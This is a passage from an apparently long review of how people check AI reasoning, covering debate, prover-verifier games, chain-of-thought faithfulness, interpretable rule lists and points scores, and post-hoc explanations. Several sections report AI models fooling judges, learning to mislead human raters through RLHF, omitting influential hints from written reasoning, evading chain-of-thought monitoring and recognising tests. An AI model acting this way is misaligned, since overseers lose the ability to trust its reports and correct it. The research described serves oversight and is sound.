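Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker model raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. Both debaters are also often copies of one model, so information missing from one is likely missing from the other. If neither has the information that a speaker's flight lands at noon, neither will object to scheduling that speaker's keynote at ten.

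*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can win honestly, follow all the rules, and still disclose information that should have stayed private. In a debate about Mrs. Lee's treatment, for example, a true and relevant argument might reveal something about her that the judge has no right to know.

### Factored evaluation

In factored evaluation, many people each judge one step of the argument without seeing the rest. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

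When a single objection is enough to reject an argument, even rare mistaken objections matter a great deal. If 50 judges each check one step and wrongly object to a sound step 2% of the time, at least one will object to a valid argument 64% of the time. Sending each disputed step to a second judge, and rejecting the argument only if both object, would reduce this to about 2%. But if each judge catches a real error 95% of the time, both will catch it only about 90% of the time.

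Some errors show up only when steps are compared. An argument might use "safe" to mean "not fatal" in step 3 and "without side effects" in step 40, and the judge of each step could reasonably approve it. Someone therefore has to read an outline of the whole argument and check that its terms keep the same meaning throughout.

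## Asking for written reasoning that a reader can follow

Questioning a model step by step, or letting two models debate, doesn't help a judge who can't understand the steps. Many recent language models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them mainly to get the final answer right, and that training doesn't require the chain of thought to make sense to a reader.

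### An argument for the answer and a report of how the model reached it

Suppose an AI system rejects a nurse's job application and explains that the post requires two years in intensive care and she has eight months. The employer can easily check both facts against the advertisement and her CV. If they are right, there is a good reason to reject her, whatever happened inside the system. But the explanation is also a claim that the system rejected her for lack of experience, and the employer can't confirm that from her CV, because the system might have accepted a man with the same eight months.

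A mathematician reading a proof needs only the argument, which can be checked without knowing how the AI system found it. When the law forbids decisions based on certain grounds, such as sex or race, an employer needs an accurate report of how the system reached its decision, because the system could state a good reason and still have relied on a forbidden one.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates legibility from explanation in the same way, and adds that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That is reasonable for a drug dose, but less so for a hiring decision, where the law regulates the reasons for the decision.

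Written reasoning also has to be complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. A chain of thought in a language the reader doesn't know can have full coverage but no legibility. A clear text that omits the decisive consideration is more dangerous, because the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

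### How prover-verifier training works

Kirchner's team at OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems. The model became more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checking the solutions became slower and less accurate.

The team then tried a training game adapted from a 2021 proposal. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the misleading role (the team calls it "sneaky") it has to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The training goes as follows:

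1. The developers collect right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They keep the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the reward doesn't depend on the verifier alone.
3. They stop when the misleading prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
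4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and train a new verifier, which now learns from the tricks that fooled the old one.
5. They train a new prover against the new verifier, and repeat.

The reward uses *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role, including that solution.

| Role | Solution | Reward if *V′* > 0 | Reward if *V′* ≤ 0 |
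|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | *V′* | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −*V′* | −1 |
| Misleading | Wrong | *V′* | −1 |
| Misleading | Right | −*V′* | −1 |

A helpful solution with *V′* = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average still gets −1, which pushes the prover toward solutions that the smaller model can follow.

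The wrong solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one discussed a lemonade seller's relatives instead of doing the calculation. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution is tidy, but it miscalculates 1150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75.

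The game only approximates the completeness and soundness of a certificate checker. No one has proved that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, but new misleading provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. The relative size of the two models also mattered. The method worked with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor tuning as the cause of both failures.

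### The human test and the legibility tax

The verifier was a stand-in for human readers, so the team also tested people. It gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the prover had trained against a small model, not people.

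Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The training reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, against about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax, and it can cancel much of the benefit to a reader. Suppose she catches 80% of the helpful prover's wrong solutions but only 50% of the other model's. Out of 100 problems, she accepts 8 wrong answers from the helpful prover (20% of 40) and 10 from the other model (50% of 20). With the helpful prover, she avoids two errors but gets 20 fewer right answers.

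The experiment covered one set of easy problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expected the method to be less useful where known answers are too hard or expensive to collect, as they would be for most legal or medical opinions.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve a problem and another write up the solution clearly. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The translator also has a misleading role, in which it argues for a wrong answer and is given the right one so that it knows which to avoid.

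| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, with one prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily. The 22.3% probably understates how well the older method can work. Kirchner and colleagues reached about 60% with much stronger models. In Kim and Lee's comparison, the single prover also had to write its proof without reasoning beforehand, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the tax.

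The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was for 43% of the test problems. It then produces an argument for a wrong answer, and the method is safe only if the reader notices the flaw. The translated solution also isn't evidence of how the solver reached its answer, so it couldn't show whether the rejected nurse's sex affected the decision.

### Later work on checkable reasoning

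Researchers still disagree about what legibility is and how to measure it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure how much a text helps a weaker reader. They cut off correct chains of thought at different points, gave the beginnings to small language models, and recorded how often those models finished the problem. The study covered more than 84,000 texts from 12 models.

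GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, came second to last on this measure, probably because its concise reasoning skips steps that a weaker reader needs. But accurate models didn't always rank low. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, came first, and its texts were among the longest and most repetitive. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, who might well prefer a shorter text with a few gaps. A developer should therefore test legibility with the kind of reader who will use the text.

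Other researchers have gone back to certificates. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains language models to translate an argument into logical constraints for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. To test a conclusion, the model adds the opposite of that conclusion to the assumptions. For example, "Patients over 65 get the lower dose", "Mrs. Lee is 67" and "Mrs. Lee does not get the lower dose" can't all be true, so if the first two are true, she gets the lower dose.

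The solver is useful only if the model translates the text accurately. If the model mistakenly adds that Mrs. Lee is 50, the assumptions contradict each other and the solver will confirm any conclusion. The reader has to check that the assumptions are true, that they match the original text, and that they don't already conflict before the opposite of the conclusion is added.

Prompting requires no training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instructs one model to accept another model's reasoning, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. A stricter version of the prompt tells the model to challenge by default and to treat any skipped step as a reason to challenge.

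### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

A clear and convincing argument may still be wrong, and some training methods make this more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If raters miss certain errors, the training rewards them.

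Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. Two training signals for the questions came from ratings, one by people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit and the other by users of a public chatbot site. The training signal for programming was whether a program passed two simple tests, because the students who judged the programs relied on tests of that kind.

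| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, raters without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, users of a chatbot site | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Each question had two possible answers, so the people who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than random guessing.

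Before the training, arguments for wrong answers often contained inconsistencies that a reader could notice. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, and they supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. The programs also became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after the training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before it.

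People spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so lack of effort doesn't explain these mistakes. But the passages were too long to read properly in three minutes, and readers with more time would probably do better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. Developers should therefore not use readers' approval as the only reward for clear reasoning. Prover-verifier training also rewards persuasion, but it checks the answers against known ones and trains each new verifier on the arguments that fooled the previous one.

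### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers test whether a chain of thought accurately describes how a model reached its answer by adding something that could influence the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then gets the same question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete description would mention it.

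*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Chen and colleagues in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. In a related test, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints came to use them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

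Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the models mentioned the hints in 69.7% of those cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6%. For some models, the gap between the two methods was larger.

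| Model | Hint mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other, and no person labeled the cases to show which method is right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice its rate in the 2025 experiment, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A vendor's claim that a model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also says which hints and which judge it used.

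How often the models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they mentioned 79.4% of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that said the model had given that answer before. An auditor who tests only with unauthorized-access hints would therefore overestimate how often the written reasoning reveals the influence of the other two kinds.

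People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 influenced answers in a similar way, and in 55.4% of them only the chain of thought referred to the hint. Young's prompt asked the model to select one answer, so the final answers may have left out the hint for brevity rather than to conceal it. But many users can't read the chain of thought, because the interfaces of leading commercial models provide only summaries of it.

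Some researchers think these experiments set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, with the hint creating a slight bias that builds up over many steps. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for evidence for C first. The steps it writes down could then be the ones that led it to C, even though they never mention the professor's opinion. This is a fair defense of the text as a partial record, but it doesn't help an employer who needs to know whether an applicant's sex influenced the decision.

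Written reasoning may also become less useful as a report of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Gizmodo in September 2026, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI says the model could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. It also says that keeping such monitoring possible remains a core goal of its research. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts fear other companies will take the same technical path further and produce models whose reasoning people can't read at all. A reader could still check an argument that such a model wrote for its answer, but would lose whatever evidence the chain of thought now gives about how the model reached it.

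### Checking for a forbidden ground

The employer who rejected the nurse can test the system directly by changing her name to a man's and running the application again. A model may give different answers to the same input, so the employer needs to run both versions several times. If the system consistently rejects the version with her name and accepts the one with the man's, the name made the difference, regardless of the written reasoning.

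*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used changes of this kind to look for biases that models' written reasoning didn't mention. In hiring decisions, five of seven models favored female candidates, and five had biases linked to Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3% to 5%, too small to change most individual decisions, so an employer also has to compare many applications. If the system accepts 400 of 1,000 old applications under men's names and 440 of the same applications under women's names, at least 40 decisions depended on the name, even though each rejection may come with a sensible argument.

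Even if changing the name makes no difference, the system may still infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as attendance at a women's college or maternity leave. The employer should vary those too, one at a time.

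## Using a model whose calculation can be read

If the employer had used a short list of written rules, the nurse it rejected could have checked whether any rule referred to sex instead of comparing hundreds of altered applications. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations should use such models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. The standard for readability therefore differs between a loan application and an X-ray.

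### A rule list for rearrest

One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS found the rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and this is the entire model:

1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
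4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old man with two prior offenses, rule 1 doesn't apply because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, so the model predicts arrest. He can check his age against his birth certificate and the offenses against court records. If one of the offenses was committed by another man with the same name, correcting the count to one changes the prediction to no arrest. Loomis couldn't work out how a correction would change his COMPAS score.

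The man can also see the grounds for the prediction. Rule 1 predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. A court that considers this unlawful can see which line to strike out. Race isn't on the list, but Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all of her datasets, so the list could still flag one racial group more often than another. Checking whether it does requires records on many people.

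None of this shows whether the man will be arrested. The list doesn't give a probability, and people have to test it on past cases to learn how often it is right. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since people in heavily policed neighborhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

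If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Older methods add rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS uses theorems to exclude large groups of lists without trying them, and it took less than a minute on the Broward County data. It can prove that no other list of the permitted kind has a lower value, but the proof applies only to the past cases.

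A reader can misunderstand why even a short list gave a prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect rule lists and decision trees often can't find an explanation that is both correct and free of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a man of 22 has five prior offenses. Someone who reads down the list might explain the prediction by saying that he is over 20, doesn't have two or three offenses, and has more than three. Only the last fact matters, because anyone with more than three offenses gets the same prediction, regardless of age. Unnecessary conditions are much harder to spot in a list of thirty rules than in a list of three, but a program can quickly compute a minimal explanation for a list or tree.

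### Points scores, additive models and concept bottlenecks

A points score assigns a whole number to each fact and adds up the numbers. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) gives the formula that New Mexico courts used to score the risk that a defendant would commit a new crime.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offense | 3 |
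| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old defendant with a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date has 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points out of 13. If the court had already dismissed the pending charge, his correct score is 4. The judge can also see that the formula leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so she can consider it separately without counting it twice. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, and many judges may not know that.

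Some readable scores perform better than others. Garrett and Rudin cite a study in which newer readable models outperformed both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, the family of scores that includes New Mexico's formula. A program called RiskSLIM chooses the points from data and converts the total into a probability. In one of its scores for rearrest within three years, a total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%, so a single wrong entry can nearly double a person's stated risk.

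An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to estimate the risk that Mrs. Lee will be readmitted. The model starts at −3.0, adds 0.8 for her age and 0.5 for her kidney results, and subtracts 0.2 because she walks without help. The total is −1.9, which the logistic function converts to a risk of 1/(1 + *e*^1.9), or about 13%. A doctor can look at each curve to see how the risk changes with that input, such as age.

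Reading a model's terms can expose a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes data in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because their asthma had led the hospital to treat them more intensively. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have discharged high-risk patients. In an additive model, a doctor can see the asthma term and have it removed.

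A concept bottleneck is a model design for images and other raw data. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a neural network to find features, such as bone spurs, that doctors use to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. A second, simpler step predicts the grade from those features alone. If the network detects bone spurs where a radiologist sees none, she can correct that entry and get a new prediction. She can't follow how the network detected the features. Later researchers also found that the feature scores can carry other information about the image, which the second step then uses without anyone noticing.

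### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many organizations keep the black box and explain its decisions with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin writes that such "explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If the second model matches the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision doesn't know whether it was described correctly.

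Perfect agreement wouldn't be enough either, because two models can make the same predictions from different facts. ProPublica, for example, fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores. Rudin objects that this didn't show that COMPAS itself used race, because its true formula may depend on age and criminal history in a way that a simple model can imitate only by adding race. Her objection is about how COMPAS calculates its scores, not about whether black defendants wrongly received high scores more often.

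A model with more inputs is also more likely to be given a wrong one. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The rule list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offenses, so the chance is about 3%.

Rudin also attributes the use of black boxes to commercial incentives. Companies can charge for secret models but have little to sell if three rules are enough, and they don't bear the harm when a wrong score keeps someone in prison longer. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company, BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why.

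She proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs as well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Garrett and Rudin apply the argument to criminal law, where they want a presumption that any AI used in a case should be a "glass box", their term for a readable model. The government would have to justify any exception. Their main reason is that defendants have rights to see the evidence and to question the expert who presents it, and these rights mean little if the expert can't say how the program reached its result. They also point out that criminal records are full of mistakes. Officials in Broward County apparently spent years making pretrial decisions with a COMPAS scale meant for parole.

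Some of these cases concern secrecy rather than complexity. New York City's medical examiner refused to disclose the code of its DNA program. After a federal judge ordered disclosure, experts found serious flaws and the office stopped using the program. Disclosing the code was enough to make the program checkable, although few defendants could have read the code themselves.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

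Rudin originally claimed that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and her team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data. A 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model was just as accurate and won a prize from FICO, the credit-scoring company.

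Later claims for readable models are stronger. In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) told the US National Institute of Justice that requiring such models would not reduce performance. They limited this claim to AI that makes predictions and excluded large language models.

Rudin gives a reason why accurate readable models might be common. When data is limited, many models are often nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The argument is most convincing for outcomes that depend heavily on chance, such as rearrest. A large set makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one.

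COMPAS is weak evidence for the general claim, though people often cite it. The rule list matches COMPAS on the Broward County data, but Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that three rules can match the best black box. Rudin's evidence for that comes from separate studies of rearrest, in which small models performed about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

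Comparisons across many kinds of tables have mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) tested models on seven datasets and scored them from 0 to 1, giving every class equal weight. The best black box beat the better of two traditional readable models, a decision tree and logistic regression, by less than 0.05 on five datasets. On the other two, the gaps were 0.098 and 0.190. *XNNTab*'s own model, a neural network with features meant to be readable, reduced the largest gap to 0.004. Its developers class it as fully interpretable, but a defendant would surely find it harder to follow than three rules.

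Black boxes have also improved since 2018, when Rudin wrote that no algorithm clearly dominated on data in tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes how boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, led for years until neural networks caught up. *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking, at first had several neural networks and boosted-tree methods close together at the top. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets, and Kumo-Tabular clearly leads, winning about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. This shows that the choice of algorithm matters more than Rudin thought, but not how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a points score, because a method can win often by small margins.

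The highest scores also tend to come from models that are harder to read. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, TabArena's developers found that a method performs best only when they combine several differently tuned versions of it. To check the combined output, a person would have to follow the calculation of every version.

The benefit of a black box also depends on the amount of data. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says complex models can be more accurate when the true pattern is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that on tabular data, additive models are still competitive with neural networks, particularly when the table is small, although boosted trees generally outperform neural networks. A hospital with 500 patients therefore has less reason to expect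 a benefit from a black box than a bank with ten million customers.

Someone who wants a readable model should try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 kinds on 216 datasets. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and additive models built from boosted trees were usually the best at predicting numbers. The ranking was harder to predict when the task was sorting cases into classes. Models designed to use as few terms as possible took much longer to train.

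The claim doesn't carry over easily to images, sound and text. Garrett and Rudin agree that neural networks are the best technique for such data, but argue that developers can make them partly readable. In one design, a network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched, but not why it counts them as similar.

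No model with a readable calculation can replace a black-box model for open-ended writing. Nobody has a rule list that could produce Mrs. Lee's discharge summary, so a hospital that wants AI to write it has to check the text in other ways.

### Replies from those who prefer testing

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable methods in medicine, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which a model using five vital signs predicts 75% of cardiac arrests in intensive care and a black box with hundreds of inputs predicts 85%. Among 1,000 patients who will have an arrest, the black box would identify 100 more.

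*Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often exist because developers put too little effort into the readable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help patients in the meantime. A better reply is that the hospital needs more than the 85% to decide. It also needs to know how many false alarms each model gives and what nurses do about them. A nurse can see when the five-input model raised an alarm because a sensor came loose, but she may not be able to tell with the black box. If a trial in the hospital still shows that fewer patients die with the black box, refusing it is hard to justify.

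Konrad and colleagues, who would license AI through testing and institutional review, cite an argument that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. They also note that someone can see every part of a system and still not understand how it works. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to choose a secret formula over an equally accurate open one.

Tests may not show how a model behaves in real use, because a model that can recognize a test might behave differently during it. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. This problem doesn't arise with a points score, which returns the same total for the same entries whether or not it is being tested.

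The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Garrett and colleagues want independent testing as well as readable models, because a formula anyone can follow may still predict badly. Rudin's weaker rule would help settle the dispute over accuracy, since a hospital could compare the two accuracy figures for its own task instead of relying on averages from other people's data.

### How post-hoc explanations work

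When an organization keeps a black-box model, its engineers usually add one of four kinds of explanation. One kind, the saliency map, is used for images. The simplest version calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a label, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image affect the score, but not how the network uses them.

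LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case and runs the black box on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the case's features to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and reports each feature's weight.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory to divide the prediction among the inputs. It starts from a comparison case, switches the inputs to the person's own values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. Since these changes can depend on the order of the switches, it averages them over all possible orders.

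The rule list shows what can go wrong. We count a prediction of arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0, and compare each of two men with a man of 40 who has no prior offenses.

| Inputs to the rule list | Man of 19 with five offenses | Man of 22 with two offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40, no offenses | 0 | 0 |
| His age, no offenses | 1 | 0 |
| Age 40, his offenses | 1 | 0 |
| His age, his offenses | 1 | 1 |
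| SHAP value for age | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value for offenses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the man of 19, whichever input changes first gets all the credit, and for the man of 22, whichever changes second gets it, so each input averages 0.5 in both cases. But if a court cleared both men's records, the prediction would change only for the man of 22. A lawyer with only the SHAP values couldn't tell which client would benefit from having his record corrected.

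Two methods can also give different weights even when both are calculated correctly. If LIME used only copies of the 19-year-old man's data with at most one input replaced by its comparison value, the model would predict arrest for every copy, so both weights would be 0. SHAP gives each input a weight of 0.5 because it also includes the case where both inputs are replaced.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For the 22-year-old man, an example is "With one offense instead of two, the prediction would have been no arrest." Rudin objects that there may be many such changes and the system can't determine which is easiest for the person. For a loan applicant, it might select reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, when she could more easily have found a job that pays $500 more a week.

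### Tests of post-hoc explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to classify images. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they looked sensible even when the network's parameters were random. Maps from simpler gradient methods did change. Later researchers found that the result can also depend on the task and the measure used to compare maps, so passing or failing this test isn't conclusive on its own.

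*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies that the two methods create. The paper describes a model that used race to judge real defendants but switched to a harmless input when it detected an altered copy. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless input. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden input therefore shouldn't rely on LIME or SHAP if the developer has a reason to hide it.

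Garrett and Rudin argue that because the methods regularly disagree, nobody can know which to trust. The 2022 study they cite, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, offers a less bleak explanation for the disagreement. It shows that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the black box but use different sets of nearby cases, so none is best for every purpose. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about how changing an input would affect the prediction.

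These methods are still common, although *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes readable models as often preferable for high-stakes decisions about tabular data. Post-hoc methods remain useful for finding mistakes. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. She accepts that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this mistake.

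### Inspecting a language model's internals

Researchers can also look inside a language model for the signals that led to a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable model to imitate the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. When Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

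This is stronger evidence about the process than anything the model writes. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it left out parts of the calculation.

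As of 2026, such work can sometimes show that a particular internal feature helped produce an answer. It can't show that nothing else did, so it couldn't prove to the rejected nurse that her sex played no part. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial models don't have. Konrad and colleagues cite the clinical study of the gap between a model's internals and its answers, as well as tests in which prompting and further training changed models' behavior more effectively than adjusting their internal features.

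### What each type lets a person check

| Type | What a person can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The inputs, each step, and whether a forbidden ground appears | Whether the forecast is true, and how the rules affect different groups |
| Points score | The inputs, the addition, and which facts the score ignores | Whether the forecast is true and the points are well chosen |
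| Additive model | The contribution of each input | Whether a curve reflects a real cause or, as with asthma, past treatment |
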